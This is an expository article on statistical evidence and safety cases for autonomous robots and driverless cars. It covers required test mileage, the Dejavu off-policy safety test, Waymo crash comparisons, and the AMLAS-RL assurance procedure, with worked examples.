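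The human rate has barely changed since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates it at 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, at which the required distance is 294 million miles.

The required distance depends more on which human drivers are used for comparison than on which year. In 2025, the estimated rate ranged from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a company would need about 640 million miles without a death to show that it matches Rhode Island's drivers, and 190 million to show that it matches New Mexico's. About 30% of American road deaths involve a driver over the alcohol limit. Excluding those deaths lowers the national rate to roughly 0.77 and raises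 the required distance to about 390 million miles. Excluding the miles driven by drunk drivers as well would reduce that distance somewhat.

Many good fleets would also fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

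Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, which a short calculation reproduces. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and the safer fleet about 43.6. The fleet's count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √43.6, or 6.6. The gap of 10.9 deaths is about 1.65 standard deviations, just enough for 95% confidence. But the fleet's count will exceed its own average about half the time, so the fleet has only an even chance of demonstrating the improvement at that confidence level.

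*Automated Driving System Safety* criticises this kind of calculation for using the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small counts. The inaccuracy matters when a fleet has had between zero and ten fatal crashes, but hardly matters when the expected number is above 40. The larger problem is that developers can't run a pre-release test that results in 40 deaths.

### Testing the dangerous moments directly

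Almost all of those miles would be uneventful. RAND's report therefore suggests supplementing road mileage with accelerated testing, simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec.

Concentrated testing starts by splitting the harm rate by type of situation. If situation i comes up fᵢ times per mile, and the car causes harm in a share qᵢ of those encounters, its harm rate per mile is

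$$\lambda = f_1 q_1 + f_2 q_2 + f_3 q_3 + \cdots$$

A test track or a simulator can measure each q without waiting for the situation to come up.

Suppose a child steps out from behind a stopped car once in every 100,000 miles, and a team wants to show that its car seriously injures such a child less than once in 100 million miles. The car must then fail in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters with a dummy on a test track without a failure would be enough to show this. On the road, the team would need to drive 300 million miles to get the same number of encounters. Concentrated testing reduces the driving between encounters, but the team still needs all 3,000 of them.

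The result depends on f as much as on q. If the company starts serving schools at drop-off time, and children step out ten times as often, the same car will cause ten times the harm without failing any test. The team has to estimate f from traffic recordings or from cars already on the road, and these records have the least data on the rarest situations. The sum also includes only situations someone has listed. Before the Cruise accident in San Francisco, "a pedestrian is trapped under the car" could easily have been missing from such a list.

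Teams testing in simulation often draw situations at random but include dangerous ones more frequently than they occur in reality. They then weight each result by the situation's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose one corridor trip in 1,000 involves a patient with a walking frame at a blind corner. The robot bumps into the patient on 5% of those trips and never bumps into anyone on the others, so its true rate is one bump in 20,000 trips. If the team runs 1,000 trips and puts the patient in half of them, it will see about 25 bumps. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so together they add up to 0.05 bumps in 1,000 trips, which is the correct rate. With ordinary sampling, the team would need 20,000 trips to see one bump on average.

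The test is weakest on the 500 trips without the patient. Each has a weight of about 2, so a single bump on one of them would make the estimated rate about 40 times higher. If none of the 500 has a bump, they rule out only bump rates above 0.6%. A concentrated test can therefore measure the dangers a team suspects very precisely and still miss a much larger one in ordinary conditions.

FairTest, the 2026 program that searches for unfair episodes, concentrates its effort even more, because it keeps altering the episodes that look close to failure. This search is good at finding problems, but its failure count can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often the episodes it constructs would happen.

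Waymo reports on its safety data hub that its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what its driving system would have done instead. In the simulations, the system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced a driver who had to respond.

The 82% figure is more informative. A perfect score in the initiating role is not surprising, because a car that doesn't speed and has no drunk driver would never start many of those crashes. Both figures also come from situations in which people failed, so they can't show whether the software would cause deaths in situations that people handle easily.

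### Testing a new policy on the old one's journeys

A hospital that already has a safe delivery robot can also gather evidence from that robot's past journeys. Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, uses a baseline policy's journeys in the real environment to estimate how much harm a candidate policy would cause. The candidate doesn't act in that environment until it has passed this test.

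The team trains the candidate in a simulator, starting from the baseline, then freezes it and reweights the baseline's journeys. Suppose that on meeting a patient, the baseline waits 80% of the time and squeezes past 20% of the time, while the candidate waits 60% and squeezes past 40%. Journeys on which the baseline squeezed past get a weight of 0.4/0.2, or 2, and those on which it waited get 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If squeezing past touches the patient one time in 20 and waiting never does, 1,000 baseline journeys will include about 200 squeezes and 10 touches. With a weight of 2, the 10 touches count as 20, so the candidate's estimated rate is 0.02 touches per journey. This matches its true rate (40% of 5%), and the team can calculate it before the candidate makes a real journey.

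When a journey involves several decisions, their weights multiply. The candidate's estimated cost on one journey is

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \,\min\!\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)},\; \rho_{\max}\right) c_t$$

Here π is the baseline, π̃ is the candidate, c is the cost of a step and H is the number of steps in the recording. Ten decisions with a weight of 2 each would give one journey a weight of 1,024, which could outweigh all the others. Dejavu therefore caps the combined weight at ρ_max, which was about 2.7 in the experiments. Tangri and Calliess also penalise the candidate during training for departing from the baseline, so that fewer weights reach the cap.

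### A bound that allows the team to stop at any time

If a team checks the results as journeys come in and stops once they look good enough, the error rate of an ordinary 95% bound rises above 5%, because every check is another chance to stop on a lucky result.

Dejavu solves this problem with an imaginary gambler, who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. Let Y be the estimated cost of a journey divided by its highest possible value, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale. After journey n, the gambler's capital is

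$$K_n = K_{n-1}\left(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\right)$$

where λₙ is the size of the bet, which the gambler fixes before seeing the journey. A cheap journey increases the capital and a costly one reduces it. If the candidate's true average is at or above the limit, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The team can therefore check after every journey. At an error level α of 0.02, it releases the candidate if the capital reaches 50, which is the same as the upper bound on the candidate's cost falling to the limit.

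If the capital doesn't reach the required level within a set number of journeys, the team rejects the candidate and keeps the baseline. It can reuse the same journeys to test the next candidate, as long as nobody used them to train or choose that candidate.

The cost limit must allow for any harm after the recording stops. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, this allowance is 0.004 for a 1,000-step recording and 36.6 for a 100-step recording. One of Tangri and Calliess's three tasks has a 100-step recording and a cost limit of 1.4. No candidate could pass with an allowance of 36.6, so they presumably treated the episode as over after 100 steps.

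### One error budget for all updates

Even if each test has an error level of only 2%, a robot that gets a new policy every month would face 50 tests in about four years, and the error levels would add up to 100%. Tangri and Calliess instead set one limit on the total error level for all the tests a system will ever undergo. In their experiments this limit was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe.

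Dejavu allocates half of the 7.5% to tests against the first baseline, a sixth to tests against the second, a twelfth to tests against the third, and so on, so the total never exceeds 7.5%. The first candidate gets half of the first portion, an error level of about 1.9%, and the rest is kept for later candidates in case the first one fails.

These shrinking portions alone would soon make the tests almost impossible to pass, so when a candidate passes, Dejavu carries its error level over to the next test. This stays within the error budget because a test uses up its error level only if it passes an unsafe policy. After a long run of passes, the error level settles at about 4.9% per test. If the method's assumptions hold, the chance that any policy ever released exceeds the cost limit is at most 10%.

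### How many journeys a test needs

Tangri and Calliess also prove a lower bound on the average number of journeys, N, that a safe candidate needs in order to pass:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\ge\; 2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\max\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right),\; \frac{\Gamma}{s}\right)$$

The slack, s, is the limit minus the candidate's average estimated cost. The headroom, Γ, is the highest possible estimate for one journey minus the limit. The estimates have standard deviation σ, and κ is close to 1 when the headroom is much larger than the limit.

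At an error level of 0.02, with headroom 50 times the slack, the second term gives 2 × 3.91 × 50, or about 390 journeys. A corridor robot that makes 40 journeys a day would collect them in about ten days. If its costs vary a lot from journey to journey, the first term may be larger and the wait longer.

Showing that a candidate is safe takes far more data when its average cost is close to the limit. In one of the three tasks, the cost limit was 5 and the highest possible estimate was about 272. Even a candidate that never incurred a cost would need about 420 journeys at the same error level. A safe candidate with an average cost of 4 would need at least 2,090, but Tangri and Calliess let each test add no more than 1,024. In practice, candidates that stay well below the limit are more likely to pass their test.

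The bound also shows that Dejavu needs a very large number of trips to test for rare harm. Suppose the hospital wants at most one serious injury in a million trips. Even a candidate that never injures anyone then has a slack of only one millionth. If an injury is scored as 1 and the weight cap is 2.7, the test needs at least 21 million trips, compared with 3 million injury-free trips under the rule of three. Dejavu is therefore better suited to harms that occur within a few hundred trips, such as bumps or speeding, than to deaths.

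### What the experiments tested

Tangri and Calliess tried Dejavu on three tasks. In one, a simulated runner incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. In another, an agent has to reach a goal without entering any of 16 hazardous areas. In the third, an agent crosses a small frozen lake while avoiding icy squares. Each task had a deliberately overoptimistic training simulator and a "production" environment standing in for the real world. On the lake, for example, the agent's moves succeeded 50% of the time in training but only 30–40% of the time in production.

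They ran four methods with 20 random seeds each:

| Method | How it chose new policies | Result in the production environments |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Trained in simulation, released after passing the test | Stayed within its error budget in all three tasks, with the most reward of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Trained in simulation with a penalty for uncertainty, released without a test | Safe, with less reward |
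| High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), from 2015 | Trained and tested on separate production data | Safe, but hardly improved on the first policy |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Trained directly in production | Most reward, but often exceeded the cost limit |

Dejavu and SPiDR were not compared under quite the same conditions. Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million production steps in the running task, 8.7 million in the hazard task and 0.8 million on the lake, while SPiDR's count was zero. That count excludes the production trials Tangri and Calliess used to tune SPiDR's penalty. A hospital that couldn't run such trials safely couldn't tune SPiDR this way.

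Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm the 10% guarantee by experiment. Even if no seed exceeded the limit in a task, the exact version of the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 14% on the probability of exceeding it. Confidence in the guarantee has to come from the proof, which depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that the cap on the weights never takes effect. When it does, it removes cost from the estimate and makes the candidate look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess found that, on average, 0.80 of the weight survived the cap for the runner, 0.92 for the hazard task and 0.98 for the lake. An average of 1 would mean that the assumption held. If the runner's loss were spread evenly over its journeys, the estimate could be as much as 20 points too low, against a limit of 5. The loss probably falls mainly on later steps, which count for less, and the released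 policies did well when Tangri and Calliess measured their cost directly. But a team that used Dejavu around people should check how much of the weight survived the cap before trusting a pass.

The most important limitation is that the "production" environments were also simulators, so the results include no evidence from a physical robot. These environments differed from the training simulators in a few known ways, such as motor strength and friction, but didn't model cameras missing people or nurses changing their habits. The results do show that the test can work with a poor simulator.

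Dejavu also limits only expected cost. A candidate could pass and still concentrate its violations in a few journeys, which a per-episode budget is meant to prevent. A team could in principle score each journey as 1 if it exceeded such a budget and 0 otherwise, then test that score instead. But the weights would have to cover the whole journey, so the cap would probably remove more of them.

The method also needs a safe baseline whose choices are partly random and whose probabilities the team knows. A company launching its first driverless car has no such baseline. Human drivers might be safe enough, but nobody knows the probability that a driver will brake at a given moment, and the method has to divide by that probability. The two policies must also be similar. If the baseline never squeezes past patients, its journeys don't show what happens when a robot does.

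Tangri and Calliess assume that journeys are independent and that conditions don't change. Neither assumption fully holds in a hospital corridor, because trips on the same busy morning resemble one another and winter brings wet floors. People may also adapt to the candidate after its release. Journeys recorded while the baseline was in use can show how patients react to being squeezed past occasionally, but not how they will behave once they expect it. An inaccurate simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it produces worse candidates, which need more data or fail the test.

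### Crash rates from a large driverless fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo compares their record with that of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
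|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The crash figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage records for the same areas. They cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary a lot between districts. It counts crashes regardless of fault, both for its own cars and for human drivers.

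About 32% of injury crashes in the United States go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the difference would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such adjustment, so the overall result doesn't depend on it.

The difference in serious injuries is also unlikely to be luck. Waymo's figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The upper bound for 3 events is 7.8, which would still be a reduction of 87%.

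The totals are less convincing when Waymo divides them by city. It lists the rate of serious injury as 100% lower in three cities, because its cars had no such crashes there. The rule of three gives very different results for the three:

| City | Miles driven | Human benchmark, per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
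| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The evidence is strong in Los Angeles and barely sufficient in Austin. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet that was no safer would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected. They had 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of all injury crashes involving Waymo's cars.

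Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion using a broader range of crashes than Waymo's own comparison. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covered about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) adds that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. That fits the pattern in Waymo's figures, since its cars have less control over the drivers behind them.

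Raw crash counts can give the opposite impression. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but its fleet grew and its crash rate per distance driven fell, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). Of the 186 crashes Waymo reported between January and early October 2026, 82 happened while its car was stationary. Driverless car companies must report any contact that causes damage, while human drivers leave about 60% of their property-damage-only crashes unreported. Injury crashes are therefore easier to compare.

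### What the fleet figures leave open

Critics accept that the crash rates are low but question how far they apply. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance, and experts told the Los Angeles Times that the data reflects limited operating conditions. Waymo notes that its cities have little snow and that it can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Hughes (2026) objects that data on driverless crashes is much harder to sort through than data on crashes by human drivers.

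The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is the right comparison for judging whether the fleet has made roads safer overall, but a sober and attentive driver would set a higher standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober.

Crash figures omit some harm. To match police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, so it would not count a cyclist who swerved to avoid the car and fell. Crash figures also omit blocked junctions and illegal passes of stopped school buses.

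Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The press has reported two fatal crashes within the period of the data. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver caused a collision that involved an empty Waymo car and killed a man. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo car. A third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo's cars don't appear to have been at fault in any of the three.

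Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is fewer than the three that the national average predicts. But the upper bound for two deaths is 6.3, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is twice the human rate. The human rate includes every death, whoever caused it, so it would be unfair to count only the deaths that were Waymo's fault. Doing so would lower the total to zero and the upper bound to 1.1 per 100 million miles.

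Even the right human figure is uncertain. The national rate counts deaths per mile, while a fleet's record counts each fatal crash that one of its cars was in. One person died in the San Francisco collision, but at least five vehicles were involved, and the fleet's method would count a fatal crash for each of them. A human benchmark counted the same way would therefore probably be higher than 1.10, which would make Waymo's two cases look better.

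The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. If a new version tripled the injury crash rate and drove 2 million miles before anyone noticed, it would cause about three extra crashes but raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Waymo's fleet covered about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, so even at that pace a single version would need more than 16 months to complete the 275 million miles. Waymo approves each new version by testing it against set criteria before release, and uses its crash record as a check afterward.

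## Building the safety case

A team that has listed the possible harms, compared its simulator with the real world and collected test results still has to explain why all this justifies deploying a robot among patients. In industries where a failure can kill many people, that explanation is usually a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) uses the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

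Safety cases grew out of disasters, including the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before they can be approved, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot will bump into someone on fewer than one trip in 1,000". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as 10,000 simulated trips without a bump. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it has to include reasons why simulated trips are a good guide to real ones, which is the hard part and the easiest to leave out.

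Most safety-case methods borrow from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s divided everyday arguments into parts. Toulmin's *warrant* is the reason that links the evidence to the claim. For the corridor robot, the warrant might be that the simulator reproduces the robot's braking and the patients' movements closely enough. The *backing* supports the warrant, for instance with measurements of the real brakes. A *qualifier* gives the strength of the claim, such as 95% confidence, and a *rebuttal* names an exception, such as a wet floor.

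A full safety case contains many claims arranged as a tree. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) builds one for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A design document defines the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Hawkins then splits the top claim into one claim for each known hazard (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection), and splits those further until a test result or other record can support each claim directly.

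The top claim follows from the three below it only if the list of hazards is complete. The list in Hawkins's example leaves out allergic reactions to the pump's materials, although experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients have them. A robot's safety case would miss an unmodelled harm in the same way, however good the evidence on the listed hazards.

Hawkins also recommends keeping three types of argument apart. A *risk argument* addresses the hazards themselves, for example by showing that the robot can stop before it reaches a patient. A *confidence argument* gives reasons to trust the evidence, such as who measured the stopping distance and with what equipment. An *operational argument* covers what people must do once the robot is in use, such as keeping the floor dry. When writers mix the three, readers can go through many pages on staff training without learning whether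 the robot stops in time.

### Arguing against one's own case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, concluded that the aircraft's safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and that a competent one would have saved the aircraft.

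The best-known critic of safety cases is the engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In Hawkins's summary of the criticisms, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports their view. They often start after the design is finished, when problems are harder to fix, and they may treat the work as paperwork. Reinforcement learning makes the first problem worse because a team that has trained an agent to lower a risk score already has a graph of that score falling, and it is tempting to build the safety argument around it.

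Hawkins accepts the criticisms and makes objections part of the method. Every time the developers split a claim, they must ask what could make that part of the argument fail. A nurse's report of a bump would contradict the claim that the robot never bumps into anyone. If the developers discovered that simulated patients always step aside, the simulated trips would be poor evidence for that claim, though it could still be true.

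Hawkins gives five ways to deal with an objection. Applied to the corridor robot, they might look like this:

| Objection | Type of answer | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| A patient could tip the robot over by leaning on it | Show that the objection is wrong | Publishes the results of a tipping test |
| The robot can't stop within the gap it leaves for a walking frame | Change the system or the argument | Lowers the top speed near patients |
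| Someone may have measured the brakes before the last repair | Add a confidence argument | Records when each measurement took place, and on which robot |
| Night staff may switch the robot on | Add an operational argument | Gives one person the key and checks the log |
| Patients may learn to step out in front of it | Monitor for it | Counts how often they do so each month |

Hawkins would keep the objections in the file even after the team has answered them, so that later readers can see what the developers considered. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and suggests writing a countercase, a complete argument that the system is *not* safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also goes further, calling for separate people whose goal is to find gaps. The practice is still immature. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues found that engineers describe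 these objections inconsistently and have no standard for documenting them. They proposed a standard card for each objection.

A team that never thought of frightened patients while designing the robot may also overlook them when criticising its own argument, so Hawkins adds an independent review. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, puts more weight on the regulator, and replies to Leveson that the British and Australian offshore industries deal with confirmation bias through rigorous official challenge. Wilkinson also disputes Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, because Leveson gives no source for it. Wilkinson knows these regimes well but is hardly neutral, having worked on the British one and been the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator.

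Nobody has shown convincingly whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who work at the University of York, where much of the method comes from, call the evidence for their value poor and the worry about confirmation bias credible. The most favourable evidence that Wilkinson quotes is a 2003 literature review, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before. That benefit comes from doing the analysis, so a hospital that receives a finished safety case should ask which objections led the developers to change the robot, because the document is weak evidence if none did.

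### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS, the York guidance quoted at the start, is a procedure for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A reinforcement learning agent has no such set, because its actions determine what it experiences. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure for these agents as AMLAS-RL.

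| Stage | What the team must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the learning component has to meet, taken from the hazard analysis of the whole system |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can train and test against |
| 3. Data management | Requirements for the simulator or other source of experience, with reasons, plus a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
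| 4. Model learning | The trained policy, the developers' test results and a development log that includes the reward and any cost function |
| 5. Verification | Test results from an independent team |
| 6. Deployment | Results from testing the policy inside the complete system, and a log of its errors |

Every stage also produces a written argument, and together these arguments make up the safety case for the component. If a stage fails, the team goes back to an earlier one.

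Both versions of AMLAS assume that the requirements entering Stage 1 are correct and leave the proof to the wider safety case. A team could therefore follow all six stages and still miss a harm that the hazard study overlooked.

Stage 3 changes the most, because inspectors of a reinforcement learning system have to examine whatever generates the experience, rather than the collection of images or records used in supervised learning. Imrie and colleagues apply the same four tests that AMLAS applies to data. For the corridor simulator, *relevance* means that the simulated camera's images match what the real one would capture. *Accuracy* means that the wheels slide as they would on the real floor. *Completeness* means that the simulator includes wet floors and walking frames, and *balance* means that the robot encounters them often enough during training to learn from them.

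The verification plan also dates from Stage 3, but an independent team writes it, and the developers don't see it while they build the agent. If they knew the test would include a patient at one blind corner, they could train the robot for that corner, and a good result would be little evidence of how it handles the others. The developers run their own tests to decide whether the policy is ready to hand over, while the verifiers try to find out when it fails.

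However, the scenarios are no longer secret once a policy has failed and the developers have learned why. The verifiers then need new scenarios for the next attempt, or the second test will partly measure how well the developers remember the first.

### A delivery vehicle that nearly passed

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It must reach a goal on a field with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random positions. The zones represent hazards to the cargo, such as radiation. The vehicle steers by 48 range readings and has enough energy for 250 time steps.

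The hazard study led to three requirements. The vehicle must complete at least 60% of its missions before the energy runs out. It must not spend more than 20 time steps of a mission in unsafe zones. It may hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions, because people sent to recover a damaged vehicle would be at risk.

The developers rewarded the vehicle for getting closer to the goal and subtracted fixed penalties for entering a zone or hitting the obstacle. They trained it for 500 episodes, tested it and passed it to the verification team, with these results:

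| Test | Missions completed | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Missions with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | at least 60% | at most 20 | at most 10% |
| Developers' test, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' general test, 500 trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' test starting near the obstacle, 250 trials | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Calculation from a model of the vehicle's behaviour | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

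The vehicle passed every test except the one whose 250 trials started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle, where it missed two of the three requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to Stage 3. Random starting positions had mostly hidden this weakness, which shows the value of a targeted test. The weakness matters most at sites where missions regularly start that close to an obstacle, such as one with a pillar beside every loading bay.

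The passes are also less secure than they look. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% interval for the true completion rate is

$$0.602 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.602 \times 0.398}{1000}} \approx 0.602 \pm 0.030$$

The true rate could therefore be from about 57% to 63%, so the test doesn't establish that it is at least 60%. The developers would have needed about 626 successes to show this with 95% confidence. If the vehicle's true rate is 60.2%, they would need roughly 160,000 trials to show that it passes, so it would be better to train the vehicle to a higher success rate.

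The same arithmetic makes the failure near the obstacle uncertain too. The interval for 57.6% of 250 trials runs from about 51% to 64%, so the vehicle might meet the first requirement there. But a safety case has to show that it does, and this result is inconclusive. The vehicle might also fail the collision requirement near the obstacle, since a result of 7.6% is compatible with a true rate of almost 11%.

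A larger problem is that the tests report only the average time spent in unsafe zones. The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in these zones, because the hazard study found that about 20 steps in total could put the cargo at substantial risk. If four missions in five spent 5 steps there and the fifth spent 60, the average would be 16 and the vehicle would appear to pass, even though one load in five had three times the permitted exposure. The verifiers should have counted the missions that went over 20 steps.

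The three requirements also don't count any harm a stranded vehicle causes beyond the missed delivery. A trial ends when the vehicle arrives, crashes or runs out of energy, so the developers' figures imply that about 32% of missions ended with a stranded vehicle. On an empty field this may only be annoying, but in a hospital corridor, a robot that stopped on every third trip would get in the way of emergency teams.

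### Checking the formulas as well as the results

The last row of the table comes from model checking, in which software calculates the probability of an event from a model of how the system moves between states. The verifiers ran 5,000 more trials to estimate those probabilities. Each state recorded the vehicle's remaining energy, its distance from the obstacle and from unsafe zones, and a number, m, for the stage of its journey.

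The printed formulas contain a mix-up. Imrie and colleagues define m = 2 as a collision and m = 3 as reaching the goal, but then write the conditions to check as

$$P[m=2] \ge 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P[m=3] \le 0.1$$

As written, this requires the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of its missions and reach its goal on at most 10%. The reward formula has a similar error. It subtracts cost from reward but lists the cost of a collision as −10, so the printed formula gives the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle.

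These are probably printing errors. The calculated results agree with the other tests, which would be very unlikely if arriving and crashing had been swapped in the software. A vehicle that earned 10 points per crash would also presumably crash more often. But the same mistake in the code of a real system could be dangerous, so a reviewer should compare the formulas in the development log with the code that ran. Some errors can be found from the numbers alone. For example, 7.56% of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions, so that figure must come from a different number of trials or contain a mistake.

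The calculation also adds less independent evidence than the term "model checking" suggests. The vehicle loses one unit of energy at every step, so its energy level indicates how many steps have passed. If the model tracks energy step by step, the estimated probabilities reproduce the averages of the 5,000 trials behind them. The 60.4% is then in effect another test score, with an interval of about 59% to 62%, and doesn't rule out a failure. Model checking is more useful for other questions, such as which situations most often lead to a crash.

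### The missing step to a physical robot

Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This keeps the example short but leaves out what is probably the most difficult claim in a real safety case. The developers' results left little room for error. If a physical vehicle hit the obstacle a third more often than the simulated one, its collision rate would be just over 10% instead of 7.56%. The margin for completed missions was 0.2 percentage points.

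They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, such as the wheeled Husky, and to work out what evidence a team needs when it trains in simulation. No results from that project appear to be public yet. The closest published work from York is *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025), which describes a robot arm for handling radioactive material inside sealed boxes. The team built a test rig with an industrial arm and two cameras, copied it in a simulator, and added a makeshift glass wall to cause visual problems. Imrie and Stefanakos say a safety case would need evidence of how accurate the simulated physics is and how closely the simulated set-up matches the physical one. They don't report how often the real arm succeeded.

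In 2024, a different team wrote a safety case for a learned controller on a physical car platform, the Quanser QCar. According to Imrie and colleagues, the team applied only three of the AMLAS stages, and did so after the controller had been built. The safety case is a useful precedent for documenting a physical system, but it came too late to influence the design, which is one of the problems Leveson criticized.

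The corridor team could fill the gap with the tests described earlier, such as timing the real brakes and replaying recorded wheel movements in the simulator. Each result should support a claim about harm. Showing that the simulated stopping distance is within 5% of the real one is not enough, because the hospital needs to know whether that error could make the robot hit a patient.

### What an ethics argument adds

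A robot can meet every safety requirement and still be unfair to the people around it. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the safety case to cover such unfairness. Its template, PRAISE, replaces the claim that a system is acceptably safe with the claim that its use is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Objections must be reasonable to count, so a company isn't entitled to a veto just because it would lose money.

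The template uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. A fifth, transparency, supports the others. The team first draws up three tables, listing who benefits, who bears the remaining risks and whose freedom the system restricts. It then compares the three. For the corridor robot, a shortened version might be:

| Group | Benefit | Risk or burden | Chance to agree or refuse |
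|---|---|---|---|
| Patients waiting for medicine | Faster delivery | Delay if the robot gets stuck | Could ask for a person instead |
| Nurses | Less walking | Freeing a stuck robot | Through their managers or union |
| Patients asleep near the corridor | None | Broken sleep | None |
| The porter | None | Loss of work | Little |

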